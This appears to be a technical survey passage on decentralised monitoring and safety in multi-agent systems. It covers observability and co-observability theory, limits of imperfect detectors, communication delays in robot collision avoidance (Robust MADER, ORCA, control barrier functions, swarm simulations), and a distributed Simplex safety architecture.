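*Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) gives an abstract example in which the monitors' verdicts are not enough to detect a fault. It fits a pair of agents, one that approves payments and one that makes them. In a correct run, each approval is followed by one payment. A faulty run ends with unapproved payments. Suppose there is one approval and then two payments. The monitor of approvals has seen one, as it would in a correct run with one payment. The monitor of payments has seen two, as it would in a correct run with two approvals. Both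 must answer "unknown", and no rule for combining two unknowns can recover the answer, but comparing the two counts reveals the violation.

How much must a local monitor send? Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories of the agents it watches, and let $x$ stand for what the rest of the fleet does. The two histories can share a summary only if

$$(h,x) \in G \iff (h',x) \in G \quad \text{for every } x,$$

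where $G$ is again the set of joint behaviours that the rule allows. Putting all such interchangeable histories into one group gives the smallest sufficient summary. Any further merging would create a safe run and an unsafe run with the same view.

For a budget of $100, with purchases in whole dollars and no refunds, histories with the same total are interchangeable. So are all histories whose totals exceed 100, because the violation is already certain. That leaves 102 possible summaries, which fit into 7 bits however many purchases there were. Other rules need more:

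| The rule is broken when | What each local monitor must send |
|---|---|
| A sum exceeds a limit | Its total, up to just over the limit |
| Too many different agents do something | The number of agents, or their identities if two monitors may watch the same agent |
| Several conditions have all occurred | One bit for each condition |
| Several conditions hold for the same object or time slot | For each condition, the list of objects or slots |
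| Event A happens before event B | The earliest time of A and the latest time of B |

The file belongs in the fourth row. It is a conjunction because both agents must write, but they must also write in the same slot, which increases the information needed from one bit per agent to nearly the whole log.

Detecting a forbidden sequence requires monitors to send more data when it has three steps instead of two. If the sequence is A, then B, then C, a monitor that sees only B must report the time of every B, because any of them could fall between an A and a C seen by other monitors. These summaries work only if the monitors share a clock.

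Related research examines how many different opinions a group of monitors must be able to express when some may crash and messages may take arbitrarily long. According to *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2025), this number depends on the rule's alternation number $k$, which is roughly how often the correct answer can flip as the monitors learn more. At most $k+1$ opinions are needed if the watched system does not change during the check, and a later result for a more general setting gives $2k+4$. This work assumes that monitors either report truthfully or stop. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (2026) argues that if some monitors may report things they never observed, the main difficulty is whether the others can assemble a true view at all.

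### Joint observability

Even if every local monitor sends its entire log, the pooled logs may not be enough. The theory of decentralised observation studies this case, assuming observers that know in advance which runs the system can produce. They record events separately, without timestamps, and send their logs to a central point at the end of the run.

Let $L$ be the set of possible runs, $K$ the safe ones among them, and $P_i(r)$ the log that observer $i$ records during run $r$. The set $K$ is jointly observable if there is a function $f$ such that, for every $r \in L$,

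$$r \in K \iff f(P_1(r), \dots, P_n(r)) = 1.$$

By the argument about lookalike runs, the observers' combined logs are enough to tell whether a run was safe exactly when no safe run and unsafe run give every observer the same log. *Distributed Observation Problems* (Tripakis, 2004) gives a small example where this condition fails. Event $a$ happens at one site and event $b$ at another, and only the order $ab$ is safe. One log contains $a$ and the other contains $b$, whichever came first. The agents that copy and delete a database have this problem if their logs have no timestamps.

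When a fleet has two or more observers, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every model of the fleet and every rule, whether the planned logs are sufficient to check the rule. This holds even if finite-state machines describe both the model and the rule. Tripakis (2001) proved this in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, along with the result that such an algorithm can exist for one observer.

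An algorithm with a single observer can follow a safe run and an unsafe run side by side, tracking both states. This is harder with two observers because the runs may order the sites' events differently, so one log can get ahead of the other by any amount. Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2018) attribute the difficulty to the unlimited length of the observed sequences.

The problem remains even if each observer can report only a one-bit verdict. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) considers two observers and a centre that outputs 1 exactly when their bits differ. The proof uses the puzzle of deciding whether a word $\alpha$ can be turned into a word $\beta$ using a given list of replacements, each of which works in both directions. No algorithm can solve every such puzzle.

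Yin builds a system that shows each of two observers a word. If the words are the same, or one replacement apart, the observers must send equal bits. In one special run, they see $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and must send different bits. If a chain of replacements connects $\alpha$ to $\beta$, the requirements along the chain force the observers to send equal bits in the special run too, so no pair of local rules works. If there is no chain, a working pair exists. A tool that could determine whether working local rules exist would therefore solve the puzzle of whether a chain connects $\alpha$ to $\beta$.

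The result depends on how the centre combines the observers' bits. If the centre raises an alarm when at least one observer does, or only when all do, an algorithm can determine whether suitable local rules exist.

Undecidability does not stop engineers from analysing a particular fleet. It means that they should not expect one general tool to certify any set of logs, and that it pays to choose a design that they can check. There are several ways to do this:

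- **Limit the length of a run.** If the fleet starts afresh every day and the number of possible daily runs is finite, a program can compare them all, although there may be too many in practice.
- **Avoid rules about order across sites.** Tripakis shows that the problem becomes decidable if neighbouring events that no single observer records together could always have happened in the opposite order. The logs are then sufficient exactly when an observer of all recorded events could check the rule and such swaps never change the answer. This includes the case where the designer has no model and treats every sequence as possible.
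- **Require that at least one observer can tell.** Tripakis and Rudie show that an algorithm can check this stronger condition, and that observers with finite memory are enough when it holds. The condition excludes systems such as the payment example, where only the pooled numbers settle the matter.
- **Synchronise during the run.** Cabasino, Giua and colleagues prove that two related properties are decidable for observers that synchronise with a coordinator. They also compute when the observers must do so for the coordinator to detect an illegal run immediately.

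### Co-observability

Joint observability is about determining afterwards whether a run was safe. Preventing a violation also requires that an agent able to block the next event know to block it.

Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, study this problem when the rules cover a whole system but each controller sees and controls only part of it. The controllers, called supervisors in this theory, can block certain events but cannot force any to happen. In the most common arrangement, an event can happen only if every supervisor that controls it allows it.

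The central condition is co-observability. Suppose the run so far, $s$, is safe but the event $\sigma$ would make it unsafe. Then some supervisor $i$ that controls $\sigma$ must be able to rule out every harmless explanation of what it has seen. In symbols, there must be no safe run $s'$ with

$$P_i(s') = P_i(s) \quad \text{and} \quad s'\sigma \text{ safe}.$$

*Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2016) notes that suitable supervisors exist exactly when the rule is co-observable and meets two further conditions. One is that the rule never requires the supervisors to block an event they cannot control.

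The lift that holds four robots could have an east gate and a west gate, each with its own supervisor. Two robots have entered through each gate, and a fifth is waiting at the east gate. The east supervisor should block it but has seen only two robots enter, and a third would be safe if none had used the west gate. The rule is jointly observable because the two logs together show how many robots entered, so an investigator could prove the overload afterwards. It is not co-observable, however, because neither supervisor had enough information on its own to prevent the overload.

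As with the shared budget, the remedy is either a fixed cap (here, two robots per gate) or communication. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (Komenda and Masopust, 2015) adds events from elsewhere to what each supervisor observes, in a way that guarantees co-observability. In the lift example, the west gate's report would have to arrive before the east gate admits its next robot.

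Unlike joint observability, co-observability is decidable, but checking it becomes hard for large fleets. Yin notes that the computation required grows only polynomially with the size of the system when the number of supervisors is fixed. *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* (2003) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete when that number can grow, so an efficient general method is unlikely. More flexible ways of combining the supervisors' decisions can make the problem undecidable. Ritsuka and Rudie (2022), in *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems*, show how to convert observation, diagnosis and control problems into one another, so all three are undecidable in their most general form.

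### Detectors that need not be perfect

These results concern monitors that must be right about every run. A monitor that catches most violations is still worth having, provided that its view differs often enough between safe and unsafe runs.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, state the limit as

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \text{TV}(P_{\text{safe}}, P_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

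where $P_{\text{safe}}$ and $P_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the probability distributions of the view in safe and unsafe runs, and TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of views. The bound follows because an alarm rule is a choice of which views should trigger an alarm. If the distributions are identical, a monitor that catches 90% of violations also raises an alarm on 90% of safe runs.

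Base rates can still make a guess accurate. If the two agents choose their 50 slots at random and independently, they avoid all collisions about once in $10^{29}$ periods, so the monitor can safely report a violation. If they instead use a lock that fails on one day in a hundred, and their totals are 50 and 50 whether or not it works, the best guess is "no violation" every day. That guess is right 99% of the time but misses every failure.

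A monitor can detect a failure it doesn't see directly by tracking something correlated with it. Suppose that agents with a working lock have to wait for each other, so their combined total exceeds 90 on only 10% of days. With a broken lock, it exceeds 90 on 80% of days. An alarm at that threshold catches 80% of failures without any record of a collision. If the lock is broken on about 1% of days, though, only about one alarm in thirteen is real. That may be enough to justify checking the full logs, but probably not shutting down the fleet.

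Correlations can also fill gaps in a sample. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) describes a method by Stoller and colleagues for monitors that sample a program's run to save computing time. To estimate the probability that the run satisfied the rule, the method uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which unseen states produce the visible events.

What a monitor can infer from partial records may depend heavily on such a model. Suppose a monitor sees each event with probability 0.9 and has records of the first three steps of a forbidden sequence but not the fourth. If 99% of jobs that get this far take the fourth step, the probability that it happened unseen is about 91%. If only 1% take it, the same records give a probability of about 0.1%. The estimate can be badly wrong if a new version of the agent behaves differently from the one the model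 describes.

Without such regularities, even a weak detector can need a lot of communication. *Are We Still Missing an Item?* (2024) cites a theorem that a randomised method for the disjointness problem with an error rate of $1/2 - \varepsilon$ on every input needs communication of order $\varepsilon n$. For any fixed advantage over guessing, the communication needed still grows in proportion to the number of slots.

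Han measured how much a language model's view of a small team of agents affects its ability to identify the team's faults. In each of 288 runs, Han broke one of the team's rules for sharing and using information, and the model had to identify which. It identified 26% of the faults from the agents' public messages and final action, and 63% when it also had the internal records. The public view revealed almost no faults except failed actions, which were visibly rejected. In 72 of the runs, the fault lay in which reports the team accepted or how it weighed them, and in 43 of those the team still gave the correct answer.

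## Stale positions in multi-robot collision avoidance

A robot can receive reports from every other robot in its fleet and still hit one of them, because each report describes where a neighbour was when it sent the message. The effect of this delay is fairly easy to calculate for robots, because they can move only a limited distance in a given time.

### How far a neighbour may have moved

If a robot's latest report from a neighbour is $D$ seconds old and the neighbour can travel at most $v$ metres per second, the neighbour must be within $vD$ metres of its reported position.

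Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, measured the delays between drones that sent messages directly to each other over a wireless network. The average delay was 49.8 milliseconds and the longest was 483. Their fastest drone reached 5.8 metres per second, and at that speed the two delays give radii of

$$5.8 \times 0.0498 \approx 0.29 \text{ m} \quad \text{and} \quad 5.8 \times 0.483 \approx 2.8 \text{ m}.$$

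A margin based on the average delay would be almost ten times too small for the slowest message.

$D$ is the age of the report, which can exceed the delay. If each drone sends a report every 100 milliseconds and the next report takes 483 milliseconds to arrive, the previous one will be 583 milliseconds old by then, and the radius will have grown to 3.4 metres.

The robot also needs room to react and stop. Suppose two robots have the same top speed $v$, take $R$ seconds to react and can brake at $a$ metres per second every second. Each then needs a stopping distance of

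$$S = vR + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

To stay $s$ metres apart, each robot should react when the distance to its neighbour's last reported position falls to

$$s + vD + 2S.$$

The neighbour can be at most $vD$ closer than reported. Both robots therefore react by the time the true gap has shrunk to $s + 2S$, and together they use up at most $2S$ of it while stopping.

With a required gap of 1 metre, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², drones flying at 5.8 m/s would have to react at a distance of 7.3 metres for the average delay and 9.8 metres for the longest. Kondo and colleagues flew their fastest drones in a space 18.4 by 7.5 metres and 2.5 metres high, where six drones could not have stayed 9.8 metres apart.

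The ball shrinks if the report includes the neighbour's velocity. Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, centre the ball on the place the neighbour would have reached at constant velocity. The neighbour can only have left that path by accelerating, so with a maximum acceleration of $a$ the radius is $\frac{1}{2}aD^2$. For the drones above, the longest delay gives a radius of 0.8 metres instead of 2.8. The method works best for recent reports. Book and Bradley's simulated robots can accelerate at 1.5 m/s², so after five seconds the radius is almost 19 metres, even though their top speed of 2 m/s means they can have travelled only 10 metres.

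A robot that relies on an old measurement of its distance to a neighbour, rather than on the neighbour's old position, must also allow for its own movement since the measurement. In *Decentralized Connectivity Maintenance with Time Delays using Control Barrier Functions*, Capelli, Fouad and colleagues (2021) studied robots that must stay close enough to keep in radio contact. In the worst case, two robots drive apart at top speed, so they add $2vD$ to each measured distance, where $v$ is the top speed and $D$ is the delay, plus an allowance for other errors. They added this margin because three real robots had let the strength of their network fall below its required minimum. Adding a delay of 0.1 seconds to a simulation reproduced the problem, and removing the delay almost eliminated it. At the robots' top speed of 0.2 metres per second, the extra distance for that delay is only 4 centimetres.

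### Control barrier functions

A fixed reaction distance treats robots that are moving apart in the same way as robots on a collision course. A control barrier function is more selective, because it limits how fast a robot may approach danger. The designer chooses a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robot has some command $u$ for which

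$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Under the inequality, $h$ can fall quickly when the robot is far from danger but cannot fall at the edge of the safe set, so a robot whose controller always obeys the inequality never leaves the set. Usually, software gives the robot the permitted command closest to the one its main controller proposed, though a Simplex decision module can also use the inequality as its test for switching.

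For the robot driving at a wall, a suitable choice is $h = d - v^2/2$, the distance it has to spare. If $a$ is now its acceleration towards the wall, then $\dot h = -v - va$. With $\alpha(h) = 8h$, the inequality becomes

$$v(1+a) \le 8\left(d - \frac{v^2}{2}\right).$$

At 8.5 metres and 4 metres per second, this gives $a \le 0$, so the robot may coast but not speed up. At 8 metres and the same speed, it gives $a \le -1$, so the robot must brake fully.

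Now replace the wall with a second robot, and suppose that each robot's controller sets its velocity directly. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their positions, $v_1$ and $v_2$ their velocities, and $h = \|p_1-p_2\|^2 - s^2$. The inequality is then

$$2(p_1-p_2)\cdot(v_1-v_2) \ge -\alpha\left(\|p_1-p_2\|^2 - s^2\right).$$

The first robot needs its neighbour's current position for both sides of the inequality. For the left side, it also needs $v_2$, the command that its neighbour is choosing at the same moment. If the robots control their acceleration instead of their velocity, the velocities become part of the state, and the designer has to differentiate $h$ once more. The resulting expression includes the neighbour's current acceleration.

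Ballotta and Talak (2024) point out in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays* that a single barrier function for a whole fleet would require every robot to know every other robot's state and action instantly. Faster radio would not fully solve this, because a robot cannot report a command it has not yet chosen.

The robots can avoid exchanging commands by splitting the inequality between them:

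$$2(p_1-p_2)\cdot v_1 \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(h), \qquad 2(p_2-p_1)\cdot v_2 \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(h).$$

Adding the two halves gives the original condition. Each robot now needs only its neighbour's position, provided the neighbour follows the same rule. But if both robots overestimate the gap, both will approach too fast.

### When two robots see different pictures

In optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each robot in a pair also takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision. *DREAM* (Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme, 2023) classifies ORCA as a short-horizon method because it produces one velocity command at a time rather than a path several seconds long.

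Under ORCA, each robot works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision with its neighbour within a set time. If their current relative velocity is one of these, the robot finds the smallest change $w$ that would make it safe. It then makes at least half of that change itself and relies on its neighbour to make the other half in the opposite direction. If robot A currently has velocity $v_A$, and $n$ is the direction of $w$, its new velocity $v$ must satisfy

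$$\left(v - \left(v_A + \tfrac{1}{2}w\right)\right)\cdot n \ge 0.$$

A robot with several neighbours has one such condition for each. It chooses the velocity closest to its preferred one that satisfies them all.

The two halves add up to the full change only if both robots calculate the same change. Suppose A is driving east and B west, straight at each other, while both drift south at half a metre per second. If each sees the other's position 0.2 seconds late, each sees the other 10 centimetres too far north and swerves south to avoid it. Because both swerve by the same amount in the same direction, their relative velocity does not change and they remain on a collision course. The swerve also makes them drift south faster, which increases the error in the next positions they receive.

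If each robot had known the other's current position, any small offset between them would have sent them to opposite sides. Each robot follows ORCA correctly and has only a small error in its estimate of the other's position, so a monitor that checked whether each robot obeyed ORCA given that robot's data would find nothing wrong.

### How much delay a swarm tolerates

Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, simulated 25 to 100 drones that shared a barrier condition while flying through a gap in a wall. The drones took turns on one radio channel, so larger swarms had older information. At 5 milliseconds per turn, a full round takes 125 milliseconds for 25 drones and 500 milliseconds for 100.

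The barrier was designed to keep the drones 0.70 metres apart, and a collision meant coming within 0.30 metres, which left a margin of 0.40 metres for errors. The first collisions happened at closing speeds of roughly 4 to 5 metres per second, which use up this margin in 80 to 100 milliseconds. The swarms avoided collisions with somewhat longer rounds than that, because a report reaches the age of a full round only just before the next one arrives. Swarms of 50 and 100 drones had no collisions with rounds of up to 125 milliseconds, and swarms of 25 had none with rounds of up to 175. When a round took 250 milliseconds, 7% of the drones collided in swarms of 25, 48% in swarms of 50 and 95% in swarms of 100. Without delay, none collided, even with the same measurement noise.

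These limits are not guarantees. Each drone could fly at 8 metres per second, so two flying straight at each other would use up the margin in 25 milliseconds. The simulation also understated the effect of noise by drawing a new measurement error every 10 milliseconds, whereas a real receiver keeps the same error until the next report. When Mikołajczyk and colleagues simulated errors that lasted between reports, the limit for 100 drones fell to between 75 and 100 milliseconds.

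In swarms of 50 drones with 250-millisecond rounds, widening the margin by raising the target distance from 0.70 to 0.90 metres increased the share of drones that collided from 48% to 72%. The gap in the wall was only 2.31 metres wide, so drones waiting to pass through could not keep the larger distance. The software then had to relax the barrier condition, and it did so most where the drones were closest together. A margin large enough to cover the delay helps only if the robots have room to keep it.

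The same outdated positions did little harm to route planning. The drones steered around congestion using the average density of the crowd within 5 metres, and a crowd that moves together keeps about the same density as it moves. Even in the swarms with the oldest information, the number of drones reaching the goal per second fell by at most a tenth. A monitor that checks for overcrowding can therefore work with much older reports than one that checks the distance between each pair of drones.

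Delay can also make other barrier methods unsafe. In *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026), robots using one such method came within about 0.78 metres of each other on average under random delays of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, although the rule required them to stay at least 1 metre apart.

### Predicting where neighbours are now

If a robot has no room for a wider margin, it can try to estimate its neighbour's current position. Ballotta and Talak trained neural networks to do this for simulated robots crossing a square three units wide. The robots were discs with a radius of 0.05, and each had to reach its own goal without touching another.

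Every message contained the sender's state, its previous command and the time. The simulation delayed each message by a random number of steps, drawn from a Poisson distribution whose mean was proportional to the number of robots within radio range. With a coefficient of 0.5 and four neighbours, the mean delay was two steps, or 0.06 seconds. One network used the messages and their ages to predict each neighbour's current position and motion relative to the robot. Another used these predictions to correct the robot's planned command. A third network learned the barrier function and was used only to train the controller.

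Ballotta and Talak ran each test 100 times and measured the share of runs without collisions. With instant communication, robots that could move in any direction never collided, even at twice the density used in training, and car-like robots avoided collisions in over 80% of runs. Delays made the controller that ignored them much less safe, and adding the predictor recovered a good part of the lost safety. Safety still fell when the fleet was more crowded than in training and the delays were longer.

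The learned controller has no safety guarantee. Ballotta and Talak prove that a true barrier function keeps the fleet safe when information arrives without delay, but they did not verify that their network satisfies the inequality in every state or bound the predictor's error. Even if 100 runs produced no collisions, the collision rate could still be as high as 3% per run, at 95% confidence.

The design also handles missing messages poorly. A robot discards a neighbour's reports once they are more than five steps old, or ten for the car-like robots. If no newer report arrives, the robot ignores that neighbour when computing its commands, even though it is now least certain where the neighbour is.

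A bad predictor can be worse than none. In the 50-drone swarms with 250-millisecond rounds, Mikołajczyk and colleagues compared several:

| Method of estimating a neighbour's position | Drones that collided |
|---|---|
| Use the last report unchanged | 48% |
| Draw a line through the last two reports | 84% |
| Fit a line to the last four reports | 3% |
| Use a small neural network | 0% |
| Assume the neighbour follows the planned route | 92% |

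Two noisy positions taken close together give a very poor estimate of speed, which explains the second row. The last method failed because real drones slow down in traffic. It predicted that neighbours would be further along than they were, so drones gave way to neighbours that were not there, and most never reached the goal. The neural network's lead over the four-report fit largely disappeared when measurement errors lasted for a whole round. With short rounds, the network caused a few collisions in swarms that otherwise had none, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues recommend using prediction only when the delay is too long for the swarm to manage without it.

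The warehouse system in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) plans each group's moves to avoid every position that a robot from another group could reach in the next step. If that robot's current position is known, this rules out a collision between the groups in that step. When communication fails, the system uses a predicted position instead, so its collision avoidance is only as reliable as the prediction. If it finds no safe set of moves, the whole group waits.

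### Announcing a plan before following it

In Robust MADER, drones send each other their planned trajectories, which specify where they will be at each future moment. A position report is outdated as soon as the robot moves, but a trajectory stays accurate for as long as the drone follows it, so communication delays are dangerous only when a drone changes its plan.

The conference version of *Robust MADER* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2022) explains how the group's earlier planner, MADER, could fail when messages were delayed. A MADER drone computed a new trajectory, checked it against any that had arrived from other drones in the meantime, confirmed that no more had arrived during the check, and then switched to it. If a neighbour's new trajectory was still in transit at that moment, both drones could commit to paths that crossed.

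Robust MADER adds a waiting period:

1. The drone continues on its current trajectory while it computes a new one that avoids every trajectory it has received.
2. It checks the new trajectory against any that arrived during the computation. If there is a conflict, it starts again.
3. It broadcasts the new trajectory as a proposal but does not yet follow it.
4. For a fixed period, it keeps checking the proposal against incoming trajectories, including other drones' proposals.
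5. If it finds a conflict, it discards the proposal and stays on the old trajectory. Otherwise it commits to the new one. In both cases, it broadcasts which trajectory it is following.

The period in step 4 must be at least as long as the delay bound, the longest time that a message can take to arrive. Write $\delta$ for the delay bound and $C \ge \delta$ for the length of the check. Suppose drone B announces a proposal at time $t_B$, and drone A announces a conflicting one at the same time or later, at $t_A$. B's message reaches A no later than

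$$t_B + \delta \le t_A + C,$$

which is when A's check ends. A therefore learns of B's proposal before it can commit to its own. At least one of the two drones always discovers the conflict and stays on its old trajectory. That trajectory is safe as well, because each drone stores both the current and the proposed trajectory of every neighbour until it hears which one the neighbour chose.

Kondo and colleagues prove the result by listing twelve combinations of when one drone publishes and when the other receives. The delay bound rules out two of them, and in each of the other ten at least one drone detects the conflict. Checking pairs is enough because every collision between drones involves a pair.

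The Robust MADER paper reports simulations of ten drones swapping places across a circle, with added communication delays of 0, 50, 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds. Robust MADER avoided all collisions in 100 runs at each setting. MADER, which the abstract calls the next best asynchronous and decentralised method, avoided collisions in 83% of runs on average, falling from 95% with no added delay to 70% with the longest. A third planner, EDG-Team, avoided collisions in 99% or 100% of runs, but its drones switch to joint central planning when they are close together.

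The waiting makes trips longer. With ten moving obstacles and a 50-millisecond delay, trips averaged 15.8 seconds with Robust MADER and 10.5 seconds with MADER. In the tests without obstacles, the drones blocked each other and got stuck in up to 1% of runs at each delay.

Kondo and colleagues then tested both planners on real drones. In five one-minute flights with six drones and a central router, MADER produced seven potential collisions, while Robust MADER produced none in another five. Robust MADER also had no collisions in twelve flights where up to six drones communicated over the direct wireless network. Seven of those flights included moving obstacles.

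The safety proof did not cover all of this flying. The drones waited 50 milliseconds before committing to a new plan, but about a quarter of the delays on the direct network were longer than that. To cover the longest delay, they would have had to wait 483 milliseconds before every change of plan, and in that time a drone at top speed flies 2.8 metres along its old path. In three of the flights, a hardware fault also kept one of the six drones from publishing its trajectory. It could still receive the others' plans and avoid them, but the others could not plan around its trajectory.

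A lost message has the same effect as one that arrives too late. Kondo and colleagues state that Robust MADER does not handle lost messages, so its guarantee depends on a known delay bound and a network that eventually delivers every message.

### Working without a delay bound

AsyncBVC, an earlier planner by Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme, needs neither. Each robot uses its own sensors to locate its neighbours and places an imaginary plane between itself and each of them. Two robots cannot collide if each stays on its own side of the same plane.

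Robots plan at different times, so a neighbour may still be following a plan based on an older plane. A robot therefore has to respect the older planes as well, until it receives a message that the neighbour has made a new plan. If that message is late or lost, the robot keeps obeying restrictions it no longer needs, which leaves it less room to move but does not make it unsafe.

AsyncBVC needs no bound on message delay because messages only remove restrictions, and each robot gets its neighbours' current positions from its own sensors. The method doesn't help a robot that cannot see its neighbours, for instance around a corner.

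Kondo and colleagues criticise AsyncBVC for restricting robots too much. They also note that it guarantees safety only at the separate moments the planner checks, whereas their method guarantees safety along the whole trajectory. AsyncBVC's published tests were simulations with up to four robots.

DREAM uses the same planes but adds moving obstacles whose behaviour is uncertain. It tries to minimise both the chance of crossing a plane and the chance of hitting an obstacle. In a crowded place, it may choose a path that crosses a plane if every alternative looks more dangerous. Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme report that DREAM succeeded up to 2.15 times as often as the best competing planner in simulations with several robots. They also ran it on real drones.

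### Recent work on late and lost messages

Few of these methods have been tested in outdoor flight, with its weather, poor satellite positioning and weak radios. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, looked at 330 recent papers on robot swarms and found that 8% included outdoor experiments and only 1% included outdoor flights with more than three drones.

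In flights with eight drones, each drone computes a box that should contain every position it can reach in the next four seconds, and broadcasts it. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it moves to avoid a collision. One round of this takes about half a second, mostly because broadcasting the box takes 300 to 500 milliseconds. A box that arrives half a second late is still useful because it covers another three and a half seconds. Each drone rejects boxes that have expired.

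This also gives some protection against lost messages, because several successive boxes can reveal the same danger. If the network lost each message independently with a probability of 20%, it would lose four in a row only about once in 600 times. But real radio losses often come in bursts, so the true risk could be much higher. The boxes are also predicted simply from the drone's current velocity, so a drone that turns sharply may leave its box before it can send a new one.

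Book and Bradley reduce the number of messages instead. Each robot keeps track of what it last told each neighbour, and so knows how large a ball the neighbour must now draw around it. It sends an update when that ball becomes large compared with the distance between them, or when the two are heading for a collision. If the ball has radius $r$ and the robots are $d$ metres apart, the first of these risks is

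$$\frac{r}{r+d}.$$

The robot sends an update when the combined risk reaches 0.4. Two robots 3 metres apart would therefore exchange positions after at most 1.6 seconds, even if they were not approaching each other.

Book and Bradley prove that the robots stay apart if reports never get too old and each robot always has a command that satisfies its barrier conditions. The second condition can fail when reports are rare, because a robot surrounded by growing balls may have no safe command left. In 300 simulated chases, neither the method nor the three simpler schedules it was compared with had any collisions. The method used 77.5% fewer messages than the average of the three schedules, and 64% fewer than the one that sent one update per second. The simulated network delivered every message instantly, so the experiment tests gaps between reports but not delayed or lost reports.

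Limited radio range creates a different kind of missing information, because a robot hears nothing from robots outside that range. *R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) requires each robot's plan to stay within a radius that depends on its radio range. A robot can then certify a plan as safe for all future time using only what it hears from robots within range. The paper tests this in simulation with up to 128 vehicles.

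Delay can also disrupt how robots agree on their plans. In one common method, robots exchange proposals and adjust them until they match. In *Delay-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, Tajbakhsh, Saravanos and colleagues (2025) found that this method treats an out-of-date proposal as a real disagreement, and that the resulting errors build up. Their version gives older proposals less weight. In *Bringing Network Coding into Multi-Robot Systems*, Zaher, Solovey and Cohen (2026) keep the planner unchanged and improve the network, sending coded packets that let a receiver reconstruct lost data. One of their test cases is an overtaking car that must receive a message from another vehicle in time to pull back.

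### Agents with no speed limit

Announcing a plan and waiting could also work for software agents. Each purchasing agent could announce a purchase, wait for the delay bound, and go ahead only if its own purchase and all those announced so far fit within the budget. The last agent to announce would have heard of every earlier purchase before it spent anything, so the fleet could not overspend. This method has the same weaknesses as Robust MADER, since one lost message could let the fleet exceed its budget, and every purchase would be delayed.

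The margin calculation does not carry over to software agents. A drone's position from half a second ago is useful because the drone cannot have gone far. In that time, a software agent that had spent nothing may have ordered $100 worth of goods, and one that was only reading a database may have deleted it. No matter how recent the report is, the agent could now be in any state its permissions allow it to reach in a single action.

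Barrier functions have the same problem. They slow a robot as it approaches the edge of the safe set, but a purchase changes the remaining budget in one jump. If 10 dollars are left and an agent spends 20, the fleet goes from safe to unsafe with no point in between at which to slow the agent down. Prediction is also less reliable for software agents, because momentum keeps a drone close to its recent path for a moment, and nothing comparable keeps a language model's next actions close to its recent ones. An old report about a software agent can support a safety margin only if someone limits how fast the agent can change things, for example by capping how much it may spend per minute.

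## Spreading the safety switch among the agents

The robot that drove at a wall had one decision module, which read the robot's own state. A fleet could share one decision module, but it would need current information from every agent. If each agent has its own module, each module must decide without information about what the other agents are about to do.

### A decision module in every agent

In the Distributed Simplex Architecture, every agent has its own main controller, baseline controller and decision module. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* restricts these parts to reading the agent's own state and those of its neighbours, the agents it can sense or hear from. Agents switch between controllers independently, so some may be under main control while others are under baseline control.

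For each pair of neighbours $i$ and $j$, a barrier function $h_{ij}$ is zero or positive as long as the two can still brake in time. The decision modules run every $\eta$ seconds. Agent $i$ switches to its baseline controller if, for some neighbour $j$,

$$\min_{u_j} h_{ij}(t+\tau) < 0 \quad \text{for some } 0 < \tau \le \eta,$$

where agent $i$ follows its main controller's proposed command and $u_j$ ranges over everything the neighbour could do. It switches back when

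$$\min_{u_i,\,u_j} h_{ij}(t+\tau) > 0 \quad \text{for all } 0 < \tau \le m\eta$$

and every neighbour $j$. The return test looks $m$ steps ahead, with $m$ greater than 1, so that the agent does not flip back and forth. Similar tests cover rules that involve only one agent, such as avoiding a fixed obstacle.

Suppose two robots drive straight at each other at 2 metres per second each. They must stay 2 metres apart, each can speed up or brake by 5 metres per second every second, and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. If both brake fully, the gap shrinks by 0.8 metres before they stop, so the pair is recoverable down to a gap of 2.8 metres. But each decision module must allow for the other robot speeding up. If one brakes fully while the other accelerates fully, the gap shrinks by 0.4 metres in a step and the closing speed does not change. The module therefore rejects even a command to brake fully if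 the gap is below 3.2 metres. For a command to accelerate fully, the limit is 3.7 metres.

The safety proof uses induction over time steps to show that a recoverable pair of agents stays recoverable in any mix of modes. If at least one agent is under its main controller, that agent's decision module has just checked that the pair stays recoverable whatever the other agent does. If both are under their baseline controllers, each satisfies half of the pair's barrier condition, and the two halves add up to the full condition.

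The proof assumes that the agents update simultaneously and measure their neighbours accurately, and that each baseline controller always has a permitted command. The software also approximates how the barrier function will change during the next step, and the paper leaves bounding the error to future work.

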